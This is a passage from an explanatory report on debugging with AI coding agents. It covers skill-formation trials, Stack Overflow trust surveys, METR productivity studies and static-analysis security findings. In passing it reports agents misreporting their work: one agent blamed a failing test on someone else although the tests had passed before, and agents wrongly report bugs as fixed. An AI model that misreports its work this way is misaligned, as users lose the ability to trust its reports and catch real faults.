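Geng and colleagues compared nine students taking an introductory programming course with ten taking an advanced software engineering course. The students had an hour to build a budgeting website in Replit, a platform that hides the code by default. Across both groups, 61% of prompts were about debugging.

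The advanced students described bugs more specifically than the introductory students. On average, vague debugging prompts, such as a report that the buttons didn't work, made up 28.9% of an introductory student's prompts and 8.4% of an advanced student's. Seven of the ten advanced students wrote debugging prompts that referred to specific code, such as one asking whether line 118 of a certain file was passing the right data to a function. Only one of the nine introductory students did, and that student was one of two in the group who felt able to build and debug an intermediate-level program.

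A precise prompt gives the agent more information, but the study doesn't report whether the advanced students' bugs took fewer attempts to fix. Four students, two from each group, gave up on repairing their first version and restarted the project. Three wanted to give the AI simpler instructions, and the fourth wanted it to use a more familiar framework. The numbers are tiny, but they show that advanced training didn't always keep students from getting stuck.

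### Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to rescue it?

If programming skill helps when an agent is stuck, people who leave all their debugging to agents may be less able to step in. The best experiment on this is a randomised trial that Shen and Tamkin ran at Anthropic and reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The 52 participants were mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

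The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether participants could find an error in code and explain it. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result needs confirmation. A plausible reason is that participants without AI got more practice at fixing errors. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors were also instructive. For example, leaving out the keyword `await` causes a warning that is hard to fix without understanding how Trio runs its tasks.

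Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
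| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who kept asking the AI to debug were the slowest and scored the lowest. They were the group most like a vibe coder in a debugging loop, but there were only four of them, and they may have asked for more help because they found the tasks harder. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these differences don't show that one way of using it causes better learning.

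The newsletter Engineer's Codex criticises the trial for these tiny groups, for leaving code-writing questions out of the quiz, and for treating a 35-minute tutorial as a test of skill formation. The missing questions matter less here, because rescuing an agent depends more on reading and debugging code than on writing it. The short duration is a bigger problem. The trial shows that people learned less about a new library, but not that they lost skills they already had, and no one had to rescue a stalled agent afterwards. A direct test would have developers work with or without agents for several months, then give both groups the same stalled sessions to fix.

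Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than their chat assistant, because agents need less participation from the user. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

Evidence about longer periods is weaker. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, reports that most participants thought learning through AI was shallower than learning through reading and trial and error. But *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) found that many of 331 developers at Microsoft described learning new skills with AI, and 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond them. Both studies rely on self-reports, though participants in the trial's AI group did notice gaps in their understanding.

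Yao (2026) offers a way to reconcile these accounts in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even if one used AI alongside practice and the other used it instead of practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025, and the results are consistent with the idea that tests without AI can distinguish these two groups.

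Someone who has never programmed has no debugging skill to lose, but could still learn some from each bug. Participants in the trial who asked the agent to explain its fixes tended to score higher, but all of them could already read Python. Sajor, the graphic designer, found such explanations useless.

Users may also be getting less practice at debugging. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Part of that fall may come from people using the tool for other kinds of work. But if agents now fix more ordinary bugs without help, the bugs that still reach users will tend to be harder, and users will have had fewer easy ones to learn from.

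## How do these failures affect trust in generated code?

Developers who have watched an agent repeatedly fail to fix a bug, or wrongly report that it was fixed, have good reason to check its next change more carefully. In surveys, many developers say they distrust AI output, yet more developers use it every year. It is harder to show that failed fixes caused this distrust, or that developers' checks catch the worst mistakes.

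### Distrust in the 2025 survey

The most widely quoted figures come from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers that surveys developers every year. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33,244 people answered a question about how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output in their work:

| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Highly trust | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6% |
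| Somewhat distrust | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 19.6% |

About 46% of developers distrusted AI output, and 33% trusted it. The most experienced developers were the most wary. Among those with over ten years of work experience, 20.7% highly distrusted AI output, compared with 17.5% of those in their first five years.

In response to another question, 66% of respondents said they had run into "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", the most common problem with AI tools. The second most common, at 45.2%, was that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. Only 4% reported no problems. Almost-right fixes can also prolong a debugging loop, because each one makes another attempt seem worthwhile.

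The survey's own results support 33% for trust and 66% for complaints about almost-right answers, but other accounts give different numbers. Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust at 29%, probably counting only the people who "somewhat" trust AI. It also swaps the figures for the two complaints, giving 45% for almost-right answers and 66% for extra time spent fixing them. Waters (2026), in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, gives both 29% and 33% for trust without explaining the difference.

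About 77% of respondents said that vibe coding wasn't part of their professional work, even though the question defined it broadly as generating software from prompts. Some of the answers about trust came from people who don't use AI tools at all, since nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered the one about trust. Stack Overflow recruited the respondents, who were volunteers, mainly through its own channels. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its human-written answers as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

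### Why use can rise while trust falls

The table combines figures on use from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), on trust and favourable views from VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow data reveals the hidden productivity tax* (2025), and on distrust from a press release, Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025):

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | View them favourably |
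| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | not given | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |

Stack Overflow later noted that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option, which would weaken the comparison with 2024. But a neutral option should lower both trust and distrust, and distrust rose by 15 points. Trust and distrust also added up to only 74% in 2024, so about a quarter of respondents must have given some other answer that year too.

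The blog post attributes the fall in trust to almost-right answers. That is plausible, but Stack Overflow first asked about frustrations in 2025, so we can't tell whether this frustration had become more common. Models were also improving during this period, and a Stack Overflow researcher told VentureBeat that this made the result surprising. People may have started giving the tools harder work, or may have had more time to notice the tools' mistakes.

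An agent can be worth using even if you don't trust it, as long as checking its work is quick. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand. Asking an agent for it and checking the result take 10 minutes, and the result is right 60% of the time. If the programmer writes the function by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time is 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 minutes, which is 8 minutes less than always writing it by hand.

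A stalled debugging loop can wipe out that gain. If the programmer spends another 40 minutes on failed fix attempts before giving up on the agent, the average rises to 10 + 0.4 × (40 + 30) = 38 minutes. Someone who can't write the function by hand doesn't have the 30-minute fallback.

Developers who use AI more tend to view it more favourably. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users had a favourable view, compared with 62% of all respondents. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) describes a smaller survey in which 47% of weekly users named distrust of the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Good experiences may build trust, or people who trust AI may use it more.

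### Did trust recover in 2026?

According to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because the possible answers changed completely:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
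| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reaches 87% by adding up every answer that begins with "I trust it". But a developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose the first answer in 2026 without any change of mind. The 31% is also wrong, since the 2025 survey found 33%. (In 2024, 31% was the share who distrusted AI.)

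The question about favourable views changed less. The favourable share rose from 60% to 62% and the unfavourable share from 20% to 22%, so overall opinion hardly moved. "Very favorable" answers rose from 22.9% to 31.6%, but the milder option had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose "very favorable" instead.

Survey figures for AI tool use are also hard to compare over time. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool. The earlier figure was 79%, but Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the earlier surveys asked about tools in the "development process", while the 2026 survey asked about tools and agents in the person's "role at work".

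In the new answers, almost half of respondents say their trust depends on being able to check the output easily, and very few trust AI with important decisions. Developers' habits seem to match this. When they work with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems already in service.

InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey, which concluded that coding agents have made writing code faster but moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools and benefits from that conclusion. The finding fits the complaints in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, but it is weak evidence on its own.

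### How trust affects what people check

*Good Vibrations* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) examines how trust affects the way people vibe code. It draws on 46 Reddit discussions and 88 LinkedIn posts from spring 2025, and on interviews with 11 people who had tried vibe coding.

They describe a range of ways of working, from delegation to co-creation. In delegation, the person decides what to build and how to organise it, and the AI writes the code. In co-creation, the AI also makes design decisions, sometimes with very little oversight. People who trusted the AI more moved towards co-creation, while people who trusted it less kept to delegation, which is the more cautious of the two despite its name. If the owner of Anna's shop wanted to add saved cards, delegating would mean telling the agent where to keep the card details and who may see them. Co-creating would mean asking for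 saved cards and letting the agent decide those things.

Trust also supports what Pimenova and colleagues call flow, the pleasant state of being absorbed in the work. One interviewee found it "sort of intoxicating" to leave so many decisions to the agent. Checking code interrupts flow, and a Reddit user described being mentally exhausted by constant code review. People therefore have a reason to check less, regardless of how reliable the agent is.

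The same material describes many of the failures that might reduce trust. One interviewee complained that the model kept suggesting the same approach. Another said that an agent had blamed a failing test on somebody else, although the tests had passed before it started. A third person stopped paying attention and ended up with 30 changed files and hours of unsaved work.

Pimenova and colleagues didn't measure trust or follow anyone over time, so their theory can't show how much a failure reduces trust or whether people check more afterward. The causation could also be reversed, since someone who rarely looks at the code will find few mistakes and may therefore trust it more. Only one of the 11 interviewees had no programming experience, so the study provides little evidence about trust among people who can't check the code at all.

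Users can also distrust the wrong thing. In the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, for example, many people blamed the model for faults in the harness.

### Do developers judge their own gains well?

If trust depends on experience, it matters whether people remember that experience accurately. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of agent users agreed that agents had increased their productivity, and 38% agreed that agents had improved their code quality. A randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 found that such impressions can be badly wrong.

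METR recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Here is how the developers' estimates compare with the measured effect:

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
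| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the tasks | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%, and even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made. One possible reason is that prompting an agent and waiting for it takes less effort than writing code, so the time seems shorter. If that is right, people may also underestimate how long they spend in a debugging loop, where each attempt takes only a short message.

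METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and the results, published in February 2026, no longer showed an estimated slowdown. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect (from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second).

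METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those may well be the tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger. METR decided to redesign its experiment, and it thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

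The newer estimates measure only speed, so they don't show whether developers now judge their gains more accurately. The first trial also tested experts on code they knew well. Someone who can't program can't compare a long session with doing the same work without AI, and may be even less able to tell whether it was worth the time.

### Is light checking good enough?

A user can discover many bugs by trying the program, but security flaws often cause no visible trouble until somebody exploits them. The best evidence on how often they get into real projects comes from Baumann and colleagues, who ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on the code before and after each commit in SWE-chat. A static analyser searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. They counted a finding as new if it appeared only after the commit, and as fixed if it appeared only before:

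| Who wrote the committed code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Fixed findings per 1,000 added lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, over 99% (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Agent and human together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 |

At these rates, 10,000 lines of vibe-coded changes would add about five findings, compared with about one for human-only changes.

An analyser can flag code that an attacker couldn't exploit, and it can miss real flaws, so a clean result doesn't prove that the code is safe. Suppose the shop has a search box for orders, and the code pastes whatever the customer types into a database query. An attacker could type a fragment of a query and get everybody's orders. This is called SQL injection, and an analyser can often detect it because the pattern is visible in the code. But it may raise a false alarm if another part of the program has already made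 the text safe.

Now suppose each order has its own page, and anyone can see a stranger's order by changing the number in the page's address, because the shop has no rule that customers may see only their own orders. An analyser can easily miss this, because the code looks normal unless you know what the rule should be. It would also have missed the trouble with `clean_email`, since converting an address to lower case is ordinary code.

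The comparison between vibe coding and human-only work doesn't account for what people were building. A web shop offers more chances for this kind of flaw than a program that draws charts on its owner's computer.

The real gap could also be much smaller than the fourfold difference in the table, because copied or automatically generated files may inflate the line count of human-only commits. Such files would add many lines but few findings, making human-written code look safer than it is. Across all commits, the rate of new findings was 0.13 per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If this is an average over all added lines, vibe-coded commits contributed only about 3% of those lines, or at most 6% allowing for rounding, even though vibe coding made up 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must then contain an enormous number of lines.

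Even so, the results don't justify checking agents' code less carefully than human code. Developers' confidence in the code isn't a good guide either. Baumann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Perry, Srivastava and others in which developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code, yet felt more confident that it was secure. The agent usually won't prompt a check. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and an agent's report of success may be false.

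The amount of checking needed depends on the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. If only the owner uses a program and it holds nothing private, trying it out may be enough. The shop handles other people's addresses and payments, so its owner needs to check more than whether the checkout page works. The owner could run a static analyser without being able to read the code, and could test for the missing rule by logging in as one customer and trying to open another's order. It would still be sensible to pay a programmer to read the code that handles accounts and payments.
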